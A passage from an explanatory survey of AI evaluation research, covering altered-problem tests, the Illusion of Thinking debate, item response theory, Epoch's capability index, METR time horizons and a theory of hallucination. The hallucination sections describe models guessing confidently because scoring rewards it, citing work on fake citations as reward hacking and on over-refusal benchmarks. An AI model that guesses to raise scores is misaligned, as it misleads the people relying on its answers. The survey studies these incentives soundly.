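or 4 points, even if changing the names and numbers has no effect. Scores of 76 on one set and 84 on another would be unremarkable. For most of the models, taken one at a time, the drop from the original questions was also too small to rule out chance. That most of them dropped suggests a real effect, but they all answered the same 100 questions, so these are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, could explain some of the drop as well.

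None of this explains the drops from irrelevant clauses, which were far too large to be chance. Another possible explanation for those drops is that models assume every detail matters, because writers of school problems rarely include useless information. A model could use this shortcut, which is like those HANS exposed, and still reason correctly about everything else.

Early reasoning models did better but still lost accuracy on altered problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 279 competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 lost about 13, often because they applied the old method anyway. Simply changing names and numbers reveals little about the leading models of 2026, because they make few mistakes on school arithmetic.

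### Altered stories about beliefs

Ullman used the same method to test theory of mind, with altered stories such as the one with the transparent bag. Because he published these stories, later models may have been trained on them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories based on each of his alterations. They gave these to models including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1, along with standard psychological tests.

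Changes to the stories and prompts affected the reasoning models less. de Haan and colleagues think reasoning training made models more reliable at finding the right answer, without giving them a new way of thinking about beliefs. They draw on earlier work on mathematics and programming, where reasoning models mostly solved problems that the models they were built from could already solve in some attempts. If they are right, the models that failed in 2023 may already have had the ability.

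Claude was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could switch off entirely, so most of the differences between reasoning and ordinary models could also come from size or training data.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 another Apple group published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on four puzzles instead of mathematics benchmarks. Those benchmarks may be contaminated, and it is hard to raise their difficulty in small steps. The researchers could enlarge the puzzles without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

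One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered without extended reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much, even though they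 then only had to carry it out.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river crossings this large are rare on the internet, so the model might not have memorised any. They concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

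### Replies and reruns

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, listed the model Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen later said the paper began as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve attention.

One explanation was that the models ran out of tokens, because the Apple group required them to write out every move and limited output to 64,000 tokens. To estimate how much this limit explains, suppose that each move takes ten tokens and that a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors.

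| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The limit makes 13 discs impossible, but the models had already failed at about ten, where the full list of moves would have fitted within the limit several times over. The last column suggests that accumulated errors better explain much of the decline. As with exact match on long sums, a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of at least one error over a thousand steps. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly might also make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves that ten discs require.

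Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Writing a program avoids the output limit, but this one is a standard textbook exercise, so producing it is weak evidence of reasoning.

The other objection invalidated part of the results. With a boat that holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs. The Apple group had included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

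Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, reasoning models solved some with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when the researchers let them work through it in stages, so output limits did not fully explain the difficulty.

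In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed the difficulty of producing a long answer by asking a small OpenAI model for one Tower of Hanoi move at a time. They gave the model the strategy and had several copies vote on each move. The system solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This doesn't show that the model could have discovered the strategy, but the Apple group's models had failed even when given one.

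The remaining evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the original and does not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one answer, and they often cut their reasoning short when a puzzle got harder. The failure on three pairs also stands, because that puzzle is short and solvable.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

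The two recurring claims in these debates are that language models can't go beyond patterns they recall from training, and that they can, but unreliably. A wrong answer about kiwis is consistent with both, so researchers needed a problem that models could not have answered from recall.

Open problems in mathematics are such cases. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, by July 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

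No model could have recalled a proof that nobody had found. Claude surely used known techniques from its training text, as mathematicians do, and one could say it only recombined them. But the claim about recall was interesting because it predicted that models would fail on unfamiliar problems. If recombining patterns can include proving the Riemann hypothesis, the claim no longer predicts that failure. The strong version of the claim is therefore false for the best current systems, though it might have been closer to the truth for the small models tested in *GSM-Symbolic*.

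Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, so the proof does not measure what Claude can do alone. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so it is hard to attribute all such success to human guidance.

Correct proofs found with a proof checker are only weak evidence against the claim that language models are unreliable. The checker rejects every faulty attempt, so a system can be wrong nearly all the time and still produce a correct proof. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But a patient with a medical question usually gets one answer and has no such checker.

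GPT-5.6 Sol had settled a famous conjecture, yet it scored 7.78 per cent on games that people can learn without instructions, and changing two settings then tripled its score. Its low score on one test of new problems therefore didn't mean it couldn't solve others. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games but says it is unknown how robust this ability is. He expects it to work best where a computer can verify the answer. Testing that would require giving the model many versions of ordinary tasks that have no automatic checker and counting how often it fails.

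## From scores to underlying abilities, 2024 to 2026

A single benchmark score, like GPT-5.6 Sol's on the ARC games, is weak evidence of what a model can do in general. Psychologists have the same problem with school tests, and they use statistics to infer underlying abilities from the pattern of right and wrong answers. AI researchers have borrowed these methods to combine the scores from many benchmarks.

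### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A pupil who gets 60 per cent on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80 per cent on an easy exam. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its slope. This is the logistic function of *a*(θ − *b*), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a probability of 0.5. With ability 1, difficulty 0 and slope 1, the probability is 0.73. A slope of 2 raises it to 0.88, but for a test-taker with ability −1 the steeper slope lowers it from 0.27 to 0.12. Steep items therefore separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply, as long as their abilities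 are near the item's difficulty.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that best fit the answers. These estimates can reveal problems that an average score hides, such as an uneven mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of easy questions right, but one gets 60 per cent of hard questions right and the other 30. On a benchmark with nine easy questions for every hard one, they score 87 and 84 per cent. With equal numbers of each, they score 75 and 60. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated question difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that ten had questions spread very unevenly across the range of difficulty. Many also had large gaps in that range with no questions at all. If a model improves only within such a gap, its score may not change,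 even if researchers repeat the test many times.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Like a single item, a whole benchmark can't separate models that are all too weak or all too strong for it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, treating each benchmark as one item and assuming that a single number describes each model's capability. Two models can be compared even if they took different benchmarks, because a third model that shares some benchmarks with each can link them.

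The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the data don't determine the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty (145.4) but a different slope. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a model at 174.

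| ECI | Expected WeirdML score (slope 0.08) | Expected ARC-AGI score (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. A high ECI score therefore means that a model does better than others on benchmarks, but doesn't guarantee that it can do a particular job.

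It is also uncertain what a difference in ECI measures. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. The formula itself illustrates the problem. Suppose one replaces each capability *C* with *C*′ = 2^(*C*/10), and each difficulty *D* with *D*′ = 2^(*D*/10). The formula becomes

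*P* = 1 / (1 + (*D*′/*C*′)^*k*)

where *k* is a fixed multiple of the slope. Every predicted score stays the same, but a steady gain of ten points a year has become a doubling every year. Benchmark scores alone can't determine which description is right, just as the marks on a mercury thermometer could not establish that mercury expands evenly.

The order of the models is the same on both scales, and so is the date of any sudden break in the trend. Ho and colleagues hope to use such breaks to detect whether AI systems are speeding up AI research. In simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

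### One ability or several

The ECI assumes one general capability, and researchers have tested this assumption with factor analysis. This method looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single factor may account for most of the differences in their scores. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading.

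A general factor in benchmark scores may reflect model size rather than a general ability. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, language models vary enormously in size and larger ones do better at most things, so scores on two tests could correlate even if the tests had nothing else in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size. Attempts to predict scores from scale, meanwhile, ignore measurement error and overfit the available benchmarks.

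Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, this approach described the scores more simply than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the method based on scaling laws. These results are good evidence that size distorts the usual factors, but they don't rule out a general ability, since making a model larger might produce one. The approach is also hard to apply to leading models, because most developers no longer publish their sizes.

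Item response theory can also include several abilities. With two, the probability of a right answer is the logistic function of

*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how much the item depends on each ability and *d* reflects its difficulty. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute published in September 2026, applies this approach to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. Six of the 16 benchmarks measured general reasoning and ten measured safety. The program did not know which were which, but it found two main dimensions that matched this division, and it found them again each time the researchers repeated the analysis.

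BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, unexpectedly depended much more on general reasoning than on safety. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before its answer can show any prejudice about age. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, also depended more on reasoning, but in the opposite direction. Models that reasoned better got lower scores because WMDP counts ignorance and refusal as safe, so a developer could improve a model's score just by making it less capable.

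Items within a single benchmark can also measure different abilities. WildJailbreak contains both harmful requests and harmless ones, which test whether a model refuses too often. Ai2 found that the harmful requests measured mainly safety and the harmless ones mainly general reasoning, so a single average score mixes the two.

The two dimensions also reflect which benchmarks Ai2 chose. An analysis of ten safety tests and six reasoning tests is likely to find safety and reasoning, and it can't find an ability that none of the tests requires. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers to Epoch AI's data and uses four abilities instead of one. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. A single number may therefore work fairly well for comparing models with each other but badly for comparing them with people.

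### Capabilities as dispositions

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability is a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions, so adding more factors would not be enough to measure it. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if struck hard enough. Measuring its fragility means varying the force and recording when it breaks. Similarly, a measurement of arithmetic ability should describe how a model's chance of success changes as the sums get harder in a specified way, such as by having more digits.

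The proposed method has four steps. A researcher first decides exactly which system to test, since a model with a search tool has different capabilities from the same model without one. The researcher then hypothesizes which features of a task make it hard, measures those features without looking at how models perform, and finally varies them to see how the probability of success changes.

Most uses of item response theory in AI skip the middle two steps. An item counts as difficult because models fail it, so its difficulty can't explain why they fail. Two items with the same difficulty may require entirely different skills, and knowing the difficulty doesn't help anyone write another item that is equally hard. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the heat of a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If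 five react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

They also object that an estimate of one model's ability depends on which other models are in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's ECI may shift slightly when new results are added, even if its own scores are unchanged. Some of this movement is harmless, because better data about a benchmark should improve the estimate for every model tested on it. The objection is more serious if the models have different strengths. Adding many models that are unusually good at programming would make programming benchmarks look easier, which would lower the estimates for models that had done well on them.

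A factor can therefore predict scores without explaining them. If Kearns is right about the dominant factor, it predicts well because larger models usually do better, whatever the test. To explain a score, a theory also has to predict what happens when someone changes the task or the training. Suppose developers train a model on one mathematics benchmark and its score rises by 20 points. If the training improved a general ability, the model's scores on other tests that depend on that ability should rise too. If only that score rises, the model has probably learned something specific to the benchmark. Correlations among existing scores can't show in advance which will happen.

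Several earlier experiments came close to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend. Apple's researchers varied the number of discs in the Tower of Hanoi, and StateBench varied the number of updates to a set of variables. But each test covers only one kind of task.

### Rating what each question demands

In 2025 Zhou and colleagues introduced a more general method called ADeLe. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, also worked on the dispositional account. ADeLe uses 18 scales, each starting at 0, to rate what a question demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge. The team had GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks using written rubrics. The ratings don't depend on whether the models under test got a question right, which avoids the circularity in data-driven estimates. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

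For each model, the researchers then trained a program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly from the question's ratings. The predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure has to be compared with each model's own accuracy, because if a model gets 80 per cent of the questions right, always predicting success would be right 80 per cent of the time. The stronger evidence is that programs using the ratings predicted results on new tasks and benchmarks better than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, which would be unlikely if the scales were arbitrary.

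Questions rated as requiring specialised knowledge often require more reasoning as well, so a model that fails them may lack either one. To separate the two, a researcher would have to run an experiment with questions that differ only in the knowledge they require. The scales may also leave out things that make a question harder for models but not for people. For example, GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifted letters by 3 places but not one that shifted them by 2, and a rubric based only on human reasoning would have rated the two equally hard. However, one ADeLe scale rates how unusual a question is, which may capture part of that difference.

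### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the figure for GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is the time a person needs, not the time GPT-5 spends working. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

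The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it relies on estimates. It then fits a curve for each model:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time and α and β are fitted values. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The unit therefore comes from outside the models' scores, and unlike an ECI of 150, a horizon of two hours means something on its own.

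The time a human needs for a task is a good measure only if it tracks how hard the task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by letting difficulty follow any curve that never falls as human time increases, instead of METR's straight line. Across 26 models, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line. Because METR had chosen its unit before looking at how models performed, the data could show where the unit fails.

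### A constant rate of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation for why models fail at longer tasks. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its probability of finishing then falls by half with each additional period of fixed length, as in radioactive decay:

*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of an hour should therefore have an 80 per cent horizon of about 19 minutes. For 99 per cent reliability the horizon would be less than a minute.

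Ord found that the hypothesis fitted METR's early results fairly well. METR's original estimates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons, from March 2025, were 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.25. But its estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

Part of this gap may come from how METR fits its curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent one. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative assumptions reduce the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. If the largest changes both applied to Opus 4.5, its ratio would rise to about 0.29, close to Ord's prediction,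 but they might not occur together.

Other evidence counts against a single failure rate for all tasks. With a single rate, GPT-5 should succeed about half the time on every task close to its horizon. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third and always fails on another third. Under the same hypothesis, a model with a 30-minute horizon should complete about 95 per cent of two-minute tasks, but in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard.

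A weaker version allows the rate to vary between tasks. Suppose a model's chance of success halves every 15 minutes on half of the tasks and every 4 hours on the rest. Its overall 50 per cent horizon is then about 45 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Ratios below 0.32 are therefore expected if some kinds of task are much harder for models than others. But this version predicts very little until someone can say in advance which rate applies to which tasks, and that requires the kind of theory of task demands that Voudouris and colleagues want.

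Longer tasks would make a better test. The table compares Ord's formula with a logistic curve that has the same 50 and 80 per cent horizons.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 93% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 16% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 7% |

The two are almost identical on short tasks and differ greatly on long ones, where METR has the least data. Only 31 of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

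When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still held, a model at 174 would have a horizon of more than 60 hours, twice the length of the longest task in the set. Testing Ord's prediction at four times that horizon would require tasks that take a skilled person about six weeks of full-time work.

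## A theory of hallucination and the scoring of tests, 2025 to 2026

Most of the benchmarks described so far score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is partly why language models hallucinate, meaning that they confidently make plausible but false statements. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper argued that pretraining produces such errors and that benchmarks then discourage developers from removing them.

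### From generating text to judging it

The pretraining argument compares writing a valid response with the easier job of recognising one. Divide all plausible responses into valid ones (*V*) and errors (*E*), and count "I don't know" as valid. Then imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid responses from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this quiz if one reads its answer as "valid" whenever it gives a response a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and his co-authors proved that

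error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where the error rate is how often the model generates an error. If a model misjudges 10 per cent of the quiz, it must therefore generate errors about 20 per cent of the time, less the last two terms.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half the quiz, so each error has a 1/(2|*E*|) chance of being the next item. The model misclassifies an error as valid only if it gave that error a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice as much. The model can also misclassify a valid response by giving it too little probability. Most of the missing probability then goes to errors if they greatly outnumber valid responses.

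That last step requires the model to be calibrated. Its calibration error, δ, is the difference between the total probability it gives to responses above the cutoff and how often such responses occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would lower its loss.

### Facts that appear once

The theory makes a more specific prediction for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should make errors on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The reasoning uses a method due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, about 20 per cent of further birthdays will be ones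 the model has never seen. A calibrated model states birthdays about as often as its training text does, so it will invent most of these.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With *s* for the share of facts that appear once, *N* for the number of training examples and *E* now for the wrong answers to a single question, it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent that

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

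A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. If *s* is 0.2 and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 19 per cent with a billion training examples but only 8 per cent with a million. The figure of 20 per cent is therefore a good approximation only for very large training sets.

The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and independent of each other, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training data consist of questions like those in the test. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic but expect more errors where it fails. Some hallucinations need another explanation. For example, models often invent references to publications, even though most publications are mentioned several times online. Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to neural networks storing facts less reliably than databases do.

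Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Post-training could in principle move a language model toward this behavior.

### Why guessing pays

The second part of the theory explains why post-training hasn't eliminated hallucinations. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Web search doesn't change this, because the model still scores better on average by guessing when the search fails.

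The paper reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6. Developers who choose models and training methods by such scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

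| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8 per cent against 20.2, so its earlier, lower score had come from abstaining.

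### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy is an old one from school exams. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 (the 2025 version misprints the 3 as a 2).

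| Chance of being right | Expected score, *t* = 0.5 | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A model that is 60 per cent confident should answer under the first rule and abstain under the second. The threshold also has to suit the format. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two answers has at least a 50 per cent chance of being right, so a penalty of 1 or less gives no reason to abstain. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proved a corresponding result for systems that have to learn the answers from examples. With two possible answers, abstaining brings no gain until *t* exceeds 0.5.

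### Stating the rule in the question

Earlier researchers had usually applied penalties for wrong answers during grading, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the load limit of a lift. When the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely guesses may score best under one penalty and a model that guesses often may score best under another. Stating the penalty lets a single model adjust and do well under all of them.

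To test the effect on incentives, they gave SimpleQA to four leading models with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows both scores for each model.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
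| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, a developer who adopted the safeguard would see accuracy fall for every model. When the rule was stated, the safeguard raised scores in every case, but the gains in the middle column came from the models picking the better of their two answers, because the rule there forbids abstaining. The safeguard also helped under a hidden penalty of 1, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18.

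Even when told the rule, the models answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Whether models follow the rule

A model told to answer only above a confidence threshold can abstain more often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when they should have abstained more.

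The threshold might have had little effect because the models could not estimate how likely they were to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can estimate its chance of success. To test this, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, and their decisions still barely depended on the threshold.

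Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, to abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5 per cent. These models had learned something closer to a response to particular wording than a rule about risk. The larger models in the *Nature* paper generally abstained more as the threshold rose, so these results may not apply to them.

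### Whether scoring drives training

The case study with the safeguard shows which choice a scoring rule rewards, but it doesn't show that scoring rules made models hallucinate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes without separating their effects in an experiment.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *KARL* (2026) trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose, but the models stopped abstaining and hallucinated at high rates. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a reward that scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer with one that scores it between a wrong answer and a right one. With the second, models abstained steadily more often on one group of questions as training went on. The scoring used in training can therefore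 produce the guessing the theory predicts.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as ones with false premises or missing details. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average. The theory would predict this if the training rewarded only correct final answers, but the benchmark results can't establish the cause.

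The link between public benchmarks and the rewards developers use is less certain. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers can resist the incentive to raise benchmark scores. Human raters may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their preferences inherit the bias. Changing every benchmark would not remove that source of overconfidence.

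*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects more strongly, arguing that hallucination comes from the transformer architecture and that only an external fact-checking system can eliminate it. Both sides agree that pretraining alone will produce errors, but they disagree about how many of those errors later training can remove. The gap between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini suggests that it can remove many. Still, GPT-5-mini answered about a fifth of the questions wrongly, so the comparison doesn't show that training can eliminate hallucination.

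### Errors about facts the model knows

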